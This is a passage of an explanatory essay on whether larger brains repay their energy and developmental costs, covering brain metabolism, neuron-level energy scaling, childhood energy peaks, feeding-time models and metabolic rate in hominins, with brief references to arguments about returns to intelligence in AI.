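# Do larger brains repay their energy and resource costs?

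## What would it mean for a larger brain to pay for itself?

Brain tissue uses more energy for its weight than almost any other tissue in a vertebrate's body, and it needs a constant supply. Animals that grow a lot of it also tend to mature late and breed slowly. But a larger brain may help an animal find food, avoid predators and learn from others. Biologists compare these drawbacks and benefits in units of fitness, or expected reproductive success, because calories, years of childhood and escapes from predators have no other common measure. A larger brain "pays for itself" if it increases fitness overall. The phrase has several meanings, though, and a larger brain may pay for itself in one sense but not in another.

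Biologists care about the answer because brains differ so much in size. Mammal brains range from under 0.1 grams in the Etruscan pygmy shrew to over 9 kilograms in some large cetaceans (Mahon 2024, *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*). Most research has tried to explain these differences by the benefits of thinking well. Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2022), in *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates*, describe cases those benefits don't explain. Group-living lemurs face much the same social problems as monkeys but have clearly smaller brains, and brain size across carnivores does not follow the mental demands of finding food. Heldstab and colleagues argue that the same benefit can justify a larger brain in one lineage but not in another, depending on whether the animals can meet the extra energy demand.

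In work on artificial intelligence, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, considered whether a machine that improves its own design would gain enough from each improvement to produce the next. Part of his evidence was the history of the hominins, the human lineage after its split from the chimpanzee lineage, which he thought suggested that gains in intelligence do not become ever harder to get. The questioner in a LessWrong forum discussion, *why do people think intelligence will be easy*, drew the opposite lesson from the same history, arguing that evolution should have kept selecting for intelligence until more of it gave no net benefit, so humans may already be near the point where returns fall. Several people replied that the limits were things like calories and the width of the birth canal, which do not apply to machines.

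Researchers sometimes also draw inferences about brains from machines. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) starts from the finding that the computing needed to train a neural network grows with the square of the network's size. If brains follow the same rule, and an ordinary human brain takes 15 years to train, then a brain twice as large would need 60 years. It would require a longer childhood as well as any extra calories. However, this estimate assumes that the larger brain does no more computing per second, which looks doubtful. A brain with twice the tissue may do twice as much, in which case childhood would only double, to 30 years.

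### The basic figures

An average adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, or 2% of a 70-kilogram body. At rest it uses about 49 of the 250 millilitres of oxygen the body consumes each minute, or roughly 20%. These figures come from *Synapses*, a 2022 review of energy use in the brain. Oxygen consumption is a good guide to energy use, so the brain accounts for about a fifth of the resting metabolic rate, the energy a body uses per unit of time at rest. That is ten times its share of body weight. Some estimates are slightly higher, such as the 20 to 25% given by Heldstab and colleagues. For chimpanzees the share is only 9 to 13%, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review.

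The energy burden of a brain is heaviest in childhood. Mahon puts the brain's share of resting energy at 50 to 55% at birth and over 65% at the age of four or five. Most of the benefits of a good brain come later, so an individual who dies young never gets them.

Fossil skulls show in outline how the human brain reached its present size. Three million years ago *Australopithecus*, an early hominin, had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres, close to that of a living great ape. *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals reached roughly 1,350 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, which re-examined the size and dating of 193 fossils, found that hominin brains stayed near 500 cubic centimetres until about two million years ago, then grew substantially in *Homo*. Some *Homo* species had small brains, however. *Homo floresiensis*,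 a species about a metre tall that lived on an Indonesian island until some 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres and made sophisticated tools.

### Absolute and relative size

All the hominin figures above are absolute sizes. Relative size compares the brain with the body, but a simple ratio is misleading. Larger species tend to have larger brains, but brain size increases less than proportionally with body size, so small animals have large brains for their bodies. The brain makes up 2% of body weight in humans, compared with 10% in some shrews and small rodents.

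The usual correction is the encephalization quotient (EQ), which is a brain's actual mass divided by the mass expected for an animal of that weight. Researchers calculate the expected mass by raising body mass to a power, called the scaling exponent, and multiplying by a constant. Humans have an EQ of about 6 or 7 when the cat is used as the standard mammal. Published exponents range from about 0.55 to 0.8, and the choice greatly affects the expected mass. If one species is a thousand times as heavy as another, its brain should be about 45 times as heavy with the lower exponent and about 250 times as heavy with the higher one.

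EQ is also a poor measure of intelligence. Capuchin monkeys score 2.4 to 4.8, while gorillas and chimpanzees score 1.5 to 3, although researchers often consider the apes more able. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, a 2019 study of primates, notes that absolute brain volume predicts cognitive ability in primates better than measures that correct for body mass, while relative size better indicates how much an animal invests in its brain. Absolute size is less reliable for comparisons between primates and other animals, since a gorilla and an ox both have brains of about 500 grams but nobody expects them to behave alike.

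Weighing a larger brain's costs against its benefits requires measuring both the amount of brain tissue and the body's energy budget. The energy a brain uses depends on its absolute amount of tissue. Whether the animal can sustain that use depends on how much energy its whole body takes in and what else the body needs that energy for.

### Two steps from brain to fitness

A larger brain does not raise fitness directly. Yudkowsky separates two steps. The first is the cognitive return, the gain in thinking ability from more brain. The second is the fitness return, the gain in fitness from better thinking. The benefit of a little more brain, so far as it comes through thinking, is the product of the two:

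fitness gained per unit of brain = (thinking gained per unit of brain) × (fitness gained per unit of thinking)

If either factor is close to zero, so is the product. The first factor can be this low because one part of the brain limits the rest, so extra tissue elsewhere does little. The second can be this low because the animal already thinks well enough for the life it leads. Yudkowsky's example is a hunter who can already outwit a deer and gains nothing from outwitting it by a wider margin. He also mentions John von Neumann, who was one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century but had only one child.

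A larger brain can also be useful without improving thinking. Some fish, for example, have enlarged brains that serve an electric sense. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, note that finer senses and better control of movement may explain some changes in brain size without any gain in general cognition. They add that comparisons between species still show a clear link between relative brain size and cognition in a narrower sense.

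Some models state the steps as separate assumptions. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, published in 2018, assumes that a larger brain lowers fitness if nothing else changes, that it can store and manage more adaptive knowledge (where to find food, how to make a tool), and that such knowledge raises fitness. Natural selection responds only to the combined effect of these steps. If brains stop growing, additional tissue may no longer make individuals much cleverer, or cleverer individuals may no longer leave more children. The distinction matters particularly for the argument about AI, because only the first explanation would be evidence about how much a bigger mind improves cognition.

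### Three senses of "positive returns"

Suppose a brain of size x has a total benefit of 40 ln(x) and a total cost of 2x, both in units of fitness. The numbers are invented and the units of size are arbitrary. The logarithm gives the benefit diminishing returns, so each added unit of brain brings less benefit than the one before, while every unit adds the same cost.

Someone who says that the returns to a larger brain are positive could have any of these in mind:

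- The marginal return (or marginal benefit) is positive. This is the extra benefit from one more small unit of brain, before costs. Here it is 40/x.
- The net marginal return is positive. This is the marginal return minus the cost of the extra unit, here 40/x − 2.
- The total net benefit is positive. This is everything the brain brings minus everything it costs, here 40 ln(x) − 2x.

| Brain size | Marginal return | Net marginal return | Total net benefit |
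|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.00 | +2.00 | 72.1 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0 | 79.8 |
| 30 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 76.0 |
| 90 | 0.44 | −1.56 | about 0 |

The marginal return is positive at every size, but the net marginal return is positive only below 20. Total net benefit peaks at 20 and stays above zero until a size of about 90. An animal with a brain of 30 therefore gets a benefit far greater than the resources its brain uses, and is better off than an animal with a brain of 10, but it would do better still with a smaller brain, closer to 20.

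Several familiar arguments establish one of these claims and suggest another. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper on the value of general intelligence and its implications for AI, takes accounts of why the human brain grew and how the body met its cost as signs of powerful and persistent selection for intelligence. This may well be right about the past, and it supports the view that the brain as a whole has been worth having, but it leaves open whether the next cubic centimetre would be. On the sceptical side, Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports the view that adding brain cells indefinitely very likely runs into diminishing returns. In the example above, returns diminish from the first unit, yet growth is still worthwhile up to 20. Diminishing returns show that growth must stop somewhere if costs do not fall, but are not enough to determine the stopping point.

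The flat cost of 2 in the example is measured in fitness, but a brain uses calories. Yudkowsky treats energy as a common currency that the body can use anywhere. Energy that goes to the brain cannot go to the immune system, so the cost of brain tissue is the fitness that the same energy would have produced elsewhere. That cost would be higher in a place full of parasites, even if the tissue burned no more calories.

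### What moves the optimum

Natural selection tends to push brains towards the optimal size of 20. Below 20, individuals with slightly larger brains leave more descendants, and above 20 those with slightly smaller brains do. This pressure disappears only where the net marginal return is zero. That condition does not depend on the particular formulas. Kaplan and Robson (2002), in *The emergence of humans*, reach it in a much fuller model, in which the costs of an animal's brain come early and the benefits are spread over the years it survives. At their optimum, the lifetime benefit from a slight increase in brain size, weighted by the chance of surviving to receive it, equals the cost of that increase.

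Any brain at its optimal size has a net marginal return of zero, and this may be true of both a shrew's brain and a sperm whale's. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search*, a 2014 study of guppies, proposes that vertebrate brain sizes vary because their optima differ, and that ecology probably sets these optima. So if the benefit of the last bit of human brain only just offsets its costs, that alone is no evidence that human intelligence is near a general ceiling.

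A hard limit on brain size complicates this. If the mother's pelvis stopped brains at a size of 15, the next unit would still have a net marginal return of about +0.67, but selection couldn't favor larger brains. We would see brains stop growing, just as we would if further growth brought no net gain. But with a hard limit, a mind that didn't have to fit through a pelvis could still gain from being larger.

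If no hard limit intervenes, the best brain size depends on the benefit and cost curves. Suppose a brain of size x has benefit a ln(x) and cost cx, so that the optimal size is a/c. With a = 40 and c = 2, the optimum is 20. Raising a to 60 moves it to 30, a size that was wasteful before, while halving c instead moves it to 40. Kaplan and Robson work mainly on the benefit side. In their model, an environment where learning matters more favours a larger brain and also putting more resources into survival, since there is more to lose by dying early. Heldstab and colleagues look mainly at how animals meet the cost, for instance through a richer diet or fathers who help raise the young.

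In this simple model, a threefold increase in brain size like the one in hominins requires a/c to triple. Benefits could have tripled, costs could have fallen to a third, or benefits could have risen by half while costs halved. Brain size ends up the same in each case, so we can't distinguish them from skull measurements alone.

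## How much energy does a larger brain use?

The example above used an invented cost for brain tissue. To estimate the real cost, we start with energy, because a brain's glucose and oxygen use is much easier to measure than the offspring an animal gives up for that brain. A brain's total energy use depends on how much an average neuron uses and whether that amount changes as brains get larger.

### What neurons use energy for

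A resting neuron keeps most sodium ions outside its membrane, which maintains a voltage across it. When the neuron fires, sodium rushes in and a brief pulse of voltage, called an action potential or spike, runs along its output fibre, the axon. At a synapse, the junction with another neuron, the spike triggers the release of a chemical transmitter. In the cortex this is usually glutamate, which opens channels in the receiving cell and lets in more sodium. Pumps in the membrane then push the sodium back out, using one molecule of ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, for every three ions.

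In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) estimated where a rodent brain's signalling energy goes by counting the ions that each process lets through and converting the counts into ATP. They attributed 47% of the energy to spikes, 34% to the effects of glutamate on receiving cells, 13% to maintaining the resting voltage and 3% to recycling glutamate.

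Attwell and Laughlin's 2001 figure for spikes was too high. They had calculated the least sodium a spike could need and multiplied it by four, a factor taken from the giant axon of the squid. Later recordings showed that the main excitatory neurons of the mammalian cortex let in only 24% more than the minimum. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) redid the calculation in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*. The share for spikes fell to 21%, while the receiving side of synapses rose to 50% and the resting voltage to 20%. Releasing and recycling transmitter took the remaining 9%. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a recent review, also concludes that spikes use less energy than the 2001 budget estimated, but adds that recycling the packets that hold transmitter may use more.

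These percentages leave out upkeep, such as replacing proteins and moving materials along axons. Howarth and colleagues assume that upkeep makes up a quarter of the total, though estimates for the whole brain go as high as half. With upkeep included, their energy budget comes to 27 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, compared with 33 to 50 measured in rat grey matter. So the budget is probably right about which processes use the most energy, but it doesn't account for all of the energy used.

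The brain uses most of this energy whatever the animal is doing. According to *The restless brain*, a mental task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5%. An animal therefore can't save much energy by leaving a large brain idle between tasks.

### Scaling with volume and with neuron number

Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, collected measurements of brain metabolism in awake, resting mammals. The data covered glucose use in ten species, from mice to humans, and oxygen use in seven. On both measures, the brain's total metabolism scaled with its volume to the power of 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 0.91 for glucose. With that exponent, a brain of twice the volume uses about 82% more energy in total, but about 9% less per gram.

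Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, reused Karbowski's metabolic data for the six species in which her group had counted neurons. Their method dissolves brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counts a sample of them. She found that glucose use was proportional to the number of neurons:

| Species | Brain mass (g) | Neurons (billions) | Glucose per gram (µmol/min) | Glucose per billion neurons (µmol/min) |
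|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 5.2 |
| Rat | 1.8 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 6.1 |
| Squirrel | 5.5 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 7.0 |
| Macaque | 87 | 6.4 | 0.36 | 4.9 |
| Baboon | 149 | 10.9 | 0.44 | 6.0 |
| Human | 1,509 | 86 | 0.31 | 5.4 |

Neuron number varies about 1,200-fold in this table, but glucose per neuron varies only 1.4-fold and shows no trend with brain size.

The two results are compatible as descriptions of total energy use. Larger brains in this sample have fewer neurons per gram, with density falling roughly as brain mass to the power −0.12. If every neuron uses the same amount of energy, total energy use would rise roughly as brain mass to the power 0.88, close to the exponent of 0.87 that Herculano-Houzel reports.

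Karbowski and Herculano-Houzel disagree about the energy used per neuron. Karbowski had no neuron counts for his species, so he took neuron densities from a 1987 survey of the mammalian cortex, in which density fell with brain size with an exponent between −0.20 and −0.32. He divided cortical energy use by the number of neurons this implied and concluded that energy use per neuron rises by 12 to 48% for each tenfold increase in the size of the cortex. Herculano-Houzel replies that neuron density follows no single rule across mammals. It falls steeply with brain size in rodents (an exponent of −0.37) and only slightly in primates (−0.12), so an average over mixed species depends on which ones are sampled. By her exponents, a brain ten times as heavy has about 4 times as many neurons in rodents and about 7.5 times as many in primates.

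Herculano-Houzel's direct neuron counts are better evidence than densities from an older survey. But six species from two orders of mammals are a small sample, and a 1.4-fold spread in energy use per neuron could hide a gradual trend. The oxygen data cover only four of these species and vary 1.8-fold per neuron. For hominins, the disagreement makes little practical difference. Herculano-Houzel treats primate brain mass as proportional to neuron number, so doubling the brain's mass doubles its energy use, while Karbowski's exponent implies an 82% increase.

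### The price of 10% more neurons

Herculano-Houzel's average works out to about 6 kilocalories (kcal) a day per billion neurons, or 516 kcal a day for a human brain. Adding 10% more neurons (8.6 billion) would use about 52 kcal more a day, roughly the energy in half a banana.

This assumes that the new neurons have the usual mix of types. About 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, and most of those are tiny. The average neuron in the cortex uses about 17 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum. If only the cortex grew by 10%, it would gain just 1.6 billion neurons but would still use about 25 kcal more a day.

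A mathematical model of hominin brain growth uses a lower price. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, sets the upkeep of brain tissue at 313 megajoules per kilogram per year, which is about 205 kcal per kilogram per day. Upkeep of ordinary body tissue is 30 megajoules, about a tenth as much. Applied to the human brain in Herculano-Houzel's data, which weighs 1.51 kilograms, the different bases give these results:

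| Basis of the estimate | kcal per kg per day | Whole brain, kcal per day | 10% more brain, kcal per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herculano-Houzel, average of six species | 342 | 516 | 52 |
| Herculano-Houzel, human glucose use | 322 | 485 | 49 |
| Herculano-Houzel, human oxygen use | 246 | 371 | 37 |
| González-Forero | 205 | 309 | 31 |

More than half of the gap between the top and bottom rows comes from whether energy use is calculated from glucose or oxygen. Herculano-Houzel assumed that the brain fully burns all the glucose it takes up, at 4 kcal per gram. Burning that much glucose would need about 63 millilitres of oxygen a minute, but the human brains in her data took up only about 53. Brains convert some glucose to lactate and other products without oxygen, which releases only a small part of its energy. The 4 kcal figure is also rounded up slightly from what glucose yields. Using the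 six-species average instead of the human value adds another 31 kcal. The remaining difference, between the oxygen estimate and González-Forero's, may just reflect different underlying measurements.

As a rough check, these estimates can be compared with the energy used by the whole body. A resting adult who uses 250 millilitres of oxygen a minute burns about 1,750 kcal a day. The brain's share would be 29% on the highest estimate (516 kcal), 21% on the oxygen estimate and 18% on González-Forero's. Since most sources put the share at 20 to 25%, the highest estimate looks too high, and González-Forero's may be a little low. On these estimates, the growth of hominin brains from about 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres would have added roughly 185 to 310 kcal a day, or about 220 on the oxygen estimate.

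### The peak in childhood

These are adult figures, and a child's brain uses more energy per gram. According to *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies*, a medical review, the brain's rate of glucose use reaches the adult level at age two and twice that level at three or four. It stays there until about nine and then declines. The brain's total daily use peaks at four or five.

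Older estimates put the peak in the brain's share of resting metabolism at birth. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* cites figures of 87% for a newborn and 44% for a five-year-old, whereas Mahon's figures, given earlier, are higher at four or five than at birth. The later measurements show that a gram of brain uses different amounts of energy at different ages. If it always used the same amount, the share would be highest at birth, because a newborn's brain is very large for its body.

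Brain growth explains little of the childhood peak. *Using the Gibbs Function as a Measure of Human Brain Development Trends* points out that the brain has nearly finished growing by age four or five, and links the peak to synaptic density, which is highest at about that age. This fits the energy budget above, in which synapses use the most energy. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* found that energy use per synapse changes much less during development than energy use in the tissue as a whole. In parts of the human cortex, though, energy use per synapse also rises two- to threefold in childhood, so the number of synapses doesn't fully explain the peak.

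At six, a child's brain uses about twice as much glucose per gram as an adult's, but only 25% more oxygen. The brain therefore probably doesn't burn some of the extra glucose, so estimates of its share of the child's energy budget may be too high if they are based on glucose. The child's body still has to supply that glucose, although other tissues can use the lactate that the brain releases.

A young child's brain needs energy at the same time as the child needs it to grow and fight infections. Children's fat stores typically shrink after infancy, reach their lowest point in middle childhood and then build up again. *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?* used brain scans to explore whether the brain's energy demands help explain this pattern. If they do, children partly fuel their brains by using up fat that would otherwise protect them in a famine.

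### Slower growth and later reproduction

Animals with larger brains also take longer to mature. In *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting "demographic dilemma". Slower development delays a female's first birth and keeps each child dependent for longer, so she has fewer children in her lifetime. If a species keeps evolving larger brains, births may eventually fail to replace deaths. They argue that hominins avoided this because fathers, grandmothers and others helped to raise children, which let mothers give birth at shorter intervals.

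Suppose, to illustrate how delaying reproduction lowers fitness, that 3% of young females die each year. If a larger brain postpones the first birth by three years, only about 91% as many females survive to have one. To bring a net gain, the larger brain must make up for this 9% loss and for any reproductive years lost at the start of adulthood. It could do so by lowering the death rate, which would also mean fewer females die during the delay.

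It isn't clear how much of the delay results from a shortage of energy. If the brain takes energy that the body needs for growth, a richer diet should shorten childhood, but if a larger brain needs more years to form its connections and learn, extra food would help much less. Evidence from pregnancy and breastfeeding suggests that a shortage of energy causes at least part of the delay. Burkart and colleagues note that a human mother's metabolism could not support much more growth in the womb, and that her sustained energy expenditure peaks during breastfeeding. Human newborns have only about 30% of their adult brain mass, compared with about 40% in chimpanzees, so more of the growth happens after birth, when people other than the mother can help feed the child.

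### Is the price per neuron fixed?

A neuron's energy use can apparently change, even though the average is constant across six species. Judging by neuron density, the average human neuron, with all its branches, takes up about three times as much space as a mouse neuron but uses about the same amount of glucose. A larger cell has more membrane for ions to leak through, so human neurons must be saving energy elsewhere.

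A brain can save energy by signalling less. Attwell and Laughlin estimated that one extra spike per second in every cortical neuron would raise oxygen use in grey matter by 145 millilitres per 100 grams per hour. That is more than a quarter of what a rat's brain uses per gram, although the estimate relies on their inflated figure for the energy a spike uses. Karbowski infers that either firing rates or the chance that a spike triggers transmitter release must fall as brains get larger, because otherwise energy use would rise in proportion to the number of synapses, and so to volume. A brain that signals less may also process less information, although Karbowski notes that a lower release rate can sometimes increase the information a synapse passes on per unit of energy.

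Neurons could also use less energy without signalling less. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* (Szegedi, Douida and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on fast-spiking interneurons. These cells inhibit other neurons and are among the most active in the cortex. The human version has a less leaky membrane than the rodent version, so it needs a smaller flow of ions to change its voltage. It also fires at a lower threshold, because it lacks one type of potassium channel that opposes firing in rodents. About 60 to 80% of these cells in humans have some fatty insulation (myelin) on their axons, compared with 25 to 40% in mice. Myelin reduces the energy needed to send spikes over long distances.

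These features make an energy saving plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Szegedi and colleagues infer lower energy use from the cells' structure and electrical behaviour, without measuring how much ATP each cell uses. Some of the features also have drawbacks: a less leaky membrane reacts more slowly, and the simpler branching of the human cells leaves less room for inputs. The comparison is with rodents, so it can't show whether these features evolved as hominin brains grew or are much older. Herculano-Houzel's data also show no saving in the average human neuron, which uses slightly more glucose than a mouse's. Perhaps the features only offset the extra energy that larger cells need.

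Harvester ants provide more direct evidence that evolution can change how much energy brain tissue uses. *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* (Perl, Coto and colleagues, 2026) reports the oxygen consumption of intact brains removed from workers of 11 closely related species. Brain tissue used about ten times as much energy per milligram in the smallest species as in the largest. The brain's share of resting metabolism ranged from 38% in one of the small species to 6% in the largest. The *Pogonomyrmex rugosus* brain was twice as heavy as the *Pogonomyrmex occidentalis* brain (0.229 against 0.114 milligrams) but used slightly less energy in total (1.64 against 1.76 microwatts).

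Species on the more recent branches of the family tree tended to have brain tissue that used less energy, and Perl and colleagues take this as a sign that selection favoured lower energy use. But the brain tissue of large workers also used less energy, and with only 11 species it is hard to separate the effect of ancestry from that of body size. Perl and colleagues acknowledge that selection may instead have raised energy use in small species, whose tiny brains must handle much the same tasks. They also measured energy use per unit of mass, so if larger brains have fewer neurons per milligram, energy use per neuron will have fallen by less than tenfold, or might not have fallen at all.

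Neurons that use less energy don't necessarily make a brain that uses less energy. In the earlier example, halving the energy used per unit of brain doubled the best brain size, so total energy use would stay the same. If the benefits of a larger brain diminished more slowly than in that example, total use would rise. Economists call it a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox, when greater efficiency makes a resource more worth using and so raises its total use. Something similar could have happened in hominins, although larger benefits from thinking would also have raised the brain's total energy use. Herculano-Houzel estimates that an orangutan's brain uses about 180 kcal a day, roughly a third of her figure for a human brain, so whatever energy hominins saved on each neuron, their brains ended up using far more in total.

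## Does the food supply cap the size of a brain?

The growth of hominin brains raised daily energy needs by perhaps 220 kcal. A wild ape of human weight would need almost an hour to eat that much, if one influential estimate of feeding rates is right. Great apes already spend around seven or eight hours a day feeding. If their food yields too little energy per hour, they might be unable to support a larger brain, however useful it would be.

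### Feeding hours

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012) turned this idea into a calculation in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*. They used Kleiber's law, which predicts that a resting mammal weighing M kilograms uses 70 × M^0.75 kcal a day. For 11 primate species, from marmosets to gorillas, they divided this amount by the hours the species spends feeding each day. The estimated hourly intake rose with body mass to the power 0.526. Doubling an animal's mass therefore raises its energy needs by 68% but its hourly intake by only 44%, so it has to feed for about 17% longer.

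They then added the brain, at 6 kcal a day per billion neurons. If N is the number of neurons in billions, the required feeding time is:

hours per day = (70 × M^0.75 + 6N) ÷ (25.35 × M^0.526)

For a gorilla and for a human living on raw ape food, this gives:

| | Gorilla | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass (kg) | 124.7 | 70 |
| Neurons (billions) | 33.4 | 86 |
| Body upkeep (kcal per day) | 2,612 | 1,694 |
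| Brain (kcal per day) | 200 | 516 |
| Intake (kcal per hour) | 321 | 237 |
| Feeding time (hours per day) | 8.8 | 9.3 |

The brain accounts for 2.2 of the human's feeding hours but only 0.6 of the gorilla's.

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel doubt that an ape could sustain more than about eight hours of feeding a day. Gorillas average just under eight hours and reach ten only in extreme conditions. Orangutans, which also feed for about eight hours, lose weight when food is scarce. The formula implies that a primate feeding for eight hours can support at most 53 billion neurons, and only if it weighs about 24 kilograms. A heavier animal has less energy left for its brain after feeding its body. A gorilla would need 122 billion more neurons, and another 2 hours 12 minutes of feeding every day, for its brain to make up 2% of its body weight, as a human's does.

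By the same calculation, *Australopithecus afarensis* and *Homo habilis* would have needed to feed for 7.3 to 7.5 hours a day, much like living apes. *Homo erectus*, with an estimated 62 billion neurons, would have needed more than eight hours, and *Homo sapiens* more than nine. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that from *H. erectus* onwards, *Homo* could not have supported its brain on raw food, and that cooking probably removed the limit.

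### Weaknesses in the estimate

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculated how many calories these primates ate per hour by dividing predicted needs by observed feeding times. Nobody measured the intake itself, so the exponent of 0.526 mostly reflects the fact that larger primates feed for longer. They may do so because they can't eat any faster, or because of their diet. National Geographic's coverage of the study noted that gorillas eat a lot of leaves and need more time to get the same calories from them. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel point out that their formula gives roughly the right feeding times for baboons, chimpanzees and orangutans, but this is weak support because they used those same feeding times to build it.

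The calculation also counts some of the brain's energy twice. Kleiber's law predicts the energy use of a whole animal, including its brain. For a 70-kilogram mammal it gives 1,694 kcal a day, close to the 1,750 that a resting adult human uses, but the model adds another 516 for the brain. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel accept that this overstates the body's needs, but they think the total is probably still too low, because Kleiber's law applies to animals that are resting and fasting. However, they used the same resting figures to estimate how much apes eat per hour. If an active ape needs 50% more energy than a resting one, it must also eat 50% more per hour, so the calculated feeding time for its body stays the same. Dividing 1,750 kcal by an intake of 237 kcal an hour gives a human feeding time of 7.4 hours, barely more than the 7.2 hours of an orangutan.

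### Calories per hour

Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, dropped the link between body mass and intake per hour. In their model, daily intake is the number of hours spent foraging multiplied by the calories gained per hour, which they set at 250, 500 or 750 kcal. They kept the estimate of 6 kcal a day per billion neurons but raised body upkeep to 103 × M^0.75 to allow for moderate activity. At 500 kcal an hour, they report, a 70-kilogram human could support 100 billion neurons by foraging for five hours a day. Their equation gives about six hours, which is still far less than nine.

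The two models disagree about both needs and intake. Combining each estimate of needs with each estimate of intake, for a 70-kilogram human with 86 billion neurons, shows which matters more:

| Estimated needs | Hours at 237 kcal per hour | Hours at 500 kcal per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel: 2,210 kcal per day | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Cornélio and colleagues: 3,008 kcal per day | 12.7 | 6.0 |

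Cornélio and colleagues assume higher energy needs, which by itself would lengthen the feeding day. They calculate a shorter one only because they also assume that food comes in twice as fast.

This assumption also affects estimates of how strongly brain and body compete for energy. Cornélio and colleagues calculate that a gorilla could shrink from 110 to 100 kilograms and support 60 billion neurons instead of 33 billion on the same daily intake. They take this as evidence against a trade-off between body and brain. But it still looks like a trade-off, because the gorilla gives up a little body mass to gain many neurons. In the earlier model, a smaller gorilla also eats less per hour, so losing the same 10 kilograms would let it support only about 6 billion more neurons.

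Evidence for the higher intake comes from living hunter-gatherers. Cornélio and colleagues cite figures for the San of the Kalahari and the Hadza of Tanzania, who forage for three to five hours a day and obtain 2,140 to 3,000 kcal, or roughly 430 to 1,000 kcal an hour. But these people have modern brains, hunt with weapons, share food and cook, so their intake doesn't show that an early hominin could have done as well with raw food and simple stone tools. An ape's intake is a poor guide too, because hominins were eating meat more than two million years ago.

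Early *Homo* probably fell somewhere in between, and would not have needed to take in calories much faster than an ape. Even if we accept the higher needs in Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel's model, an intake of 300 kcal an hour, only about a quarter more than the ape figure, would reduce the human feeding day to 7.4 hours. The food supply may well limit brain size on a particular diet, but a modest improvement in the diet can raise that limit considerably.

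### A smaller gut

Another way to support a larger brain, proposed by Aiello and Wheeler (1995) in *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis*, is to use less energy elsewhere in the body. A human's resting metabolic rate is about what Kleiber's law predicts for a mammal of the same weight, even though the brain accounts for a fifth of it. Some other part of the body must therefore use less than expected. Aiello and Wheeler suggested the gut, which also uses a lot of energy for its weight and is smaller in humans than in a typical primate of our size. A small gut can only handle food that is easy to digest, so their hypothesis also requires a better diet.

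If this trade-off were a general rule, mammals with larger brains would have smaller guts. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011) tested this in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* by comparing 100 mammal species, 23 of them primates. They corrected for body mass without fat, since fat can add weight without adding much to the organs. They found no negative relation between brain size and the size of the gut, or of any other organ that uses a lot of energy. Hominins could still have been an exception, but the small human gut is then a single case, and it might simply result from eating softer, richer food.

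The expensive brain framework, which Isler and van Schaik developed from Aiello and Wheeler's idea, allows for many more ways to fuel a large brain. An animal can take in more energy or spend less on digestion, movement, growth or reproduction. The framework fits the evidence better, partly because it is harder to contradict. If a species has a large brain and a normal gut, the energy could have come from several other places. The framework does make some testable predictions, such as slower growth or reproduction in larger-brained species whose energy intake is no higher. The late maturity of larger-brained animals fits this prediction.

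### A higher metabolic rate

Humans may also use more energy in total than other apes do. In *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history*, Pontzer and colleagues (2016) found that, after adjusting for body size, humans used about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, and the gap with gorillas and orangutans was larger. Much of the difference came from higher energy use at rest. In *Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs, and the evolution of humans' unique metabolism*, Yegian and colleagues (2024) also adjusted for body composition and found that human energy use is unusually high both at rest and during activity. This adjustment matters because humans carry a lot of fat, which uses little energy, so a comparison by weight alone makes their metabolism look more ordinary than it is.

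An extra 400 kcal a day is more than enough to cover the growth of the hominin brain, and reduces the need for energy savings in the gut. But a higher metabolic rate means that humans must eat more than an ape of their size, and it doesn't explain how they get the food. At 237 kcal an hour, the extra 400 kcal would take 1.7 hours of feeding. These results also suggest that the 7.4 hours calculated above may be too low, because that figure assumed that apes use as much energy as Kleiber's law predicts. If they use less, they also eat less per hour, and a human who ate at an ape's hourly rate would have to feed for longer.

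### Meat, tools and cooking

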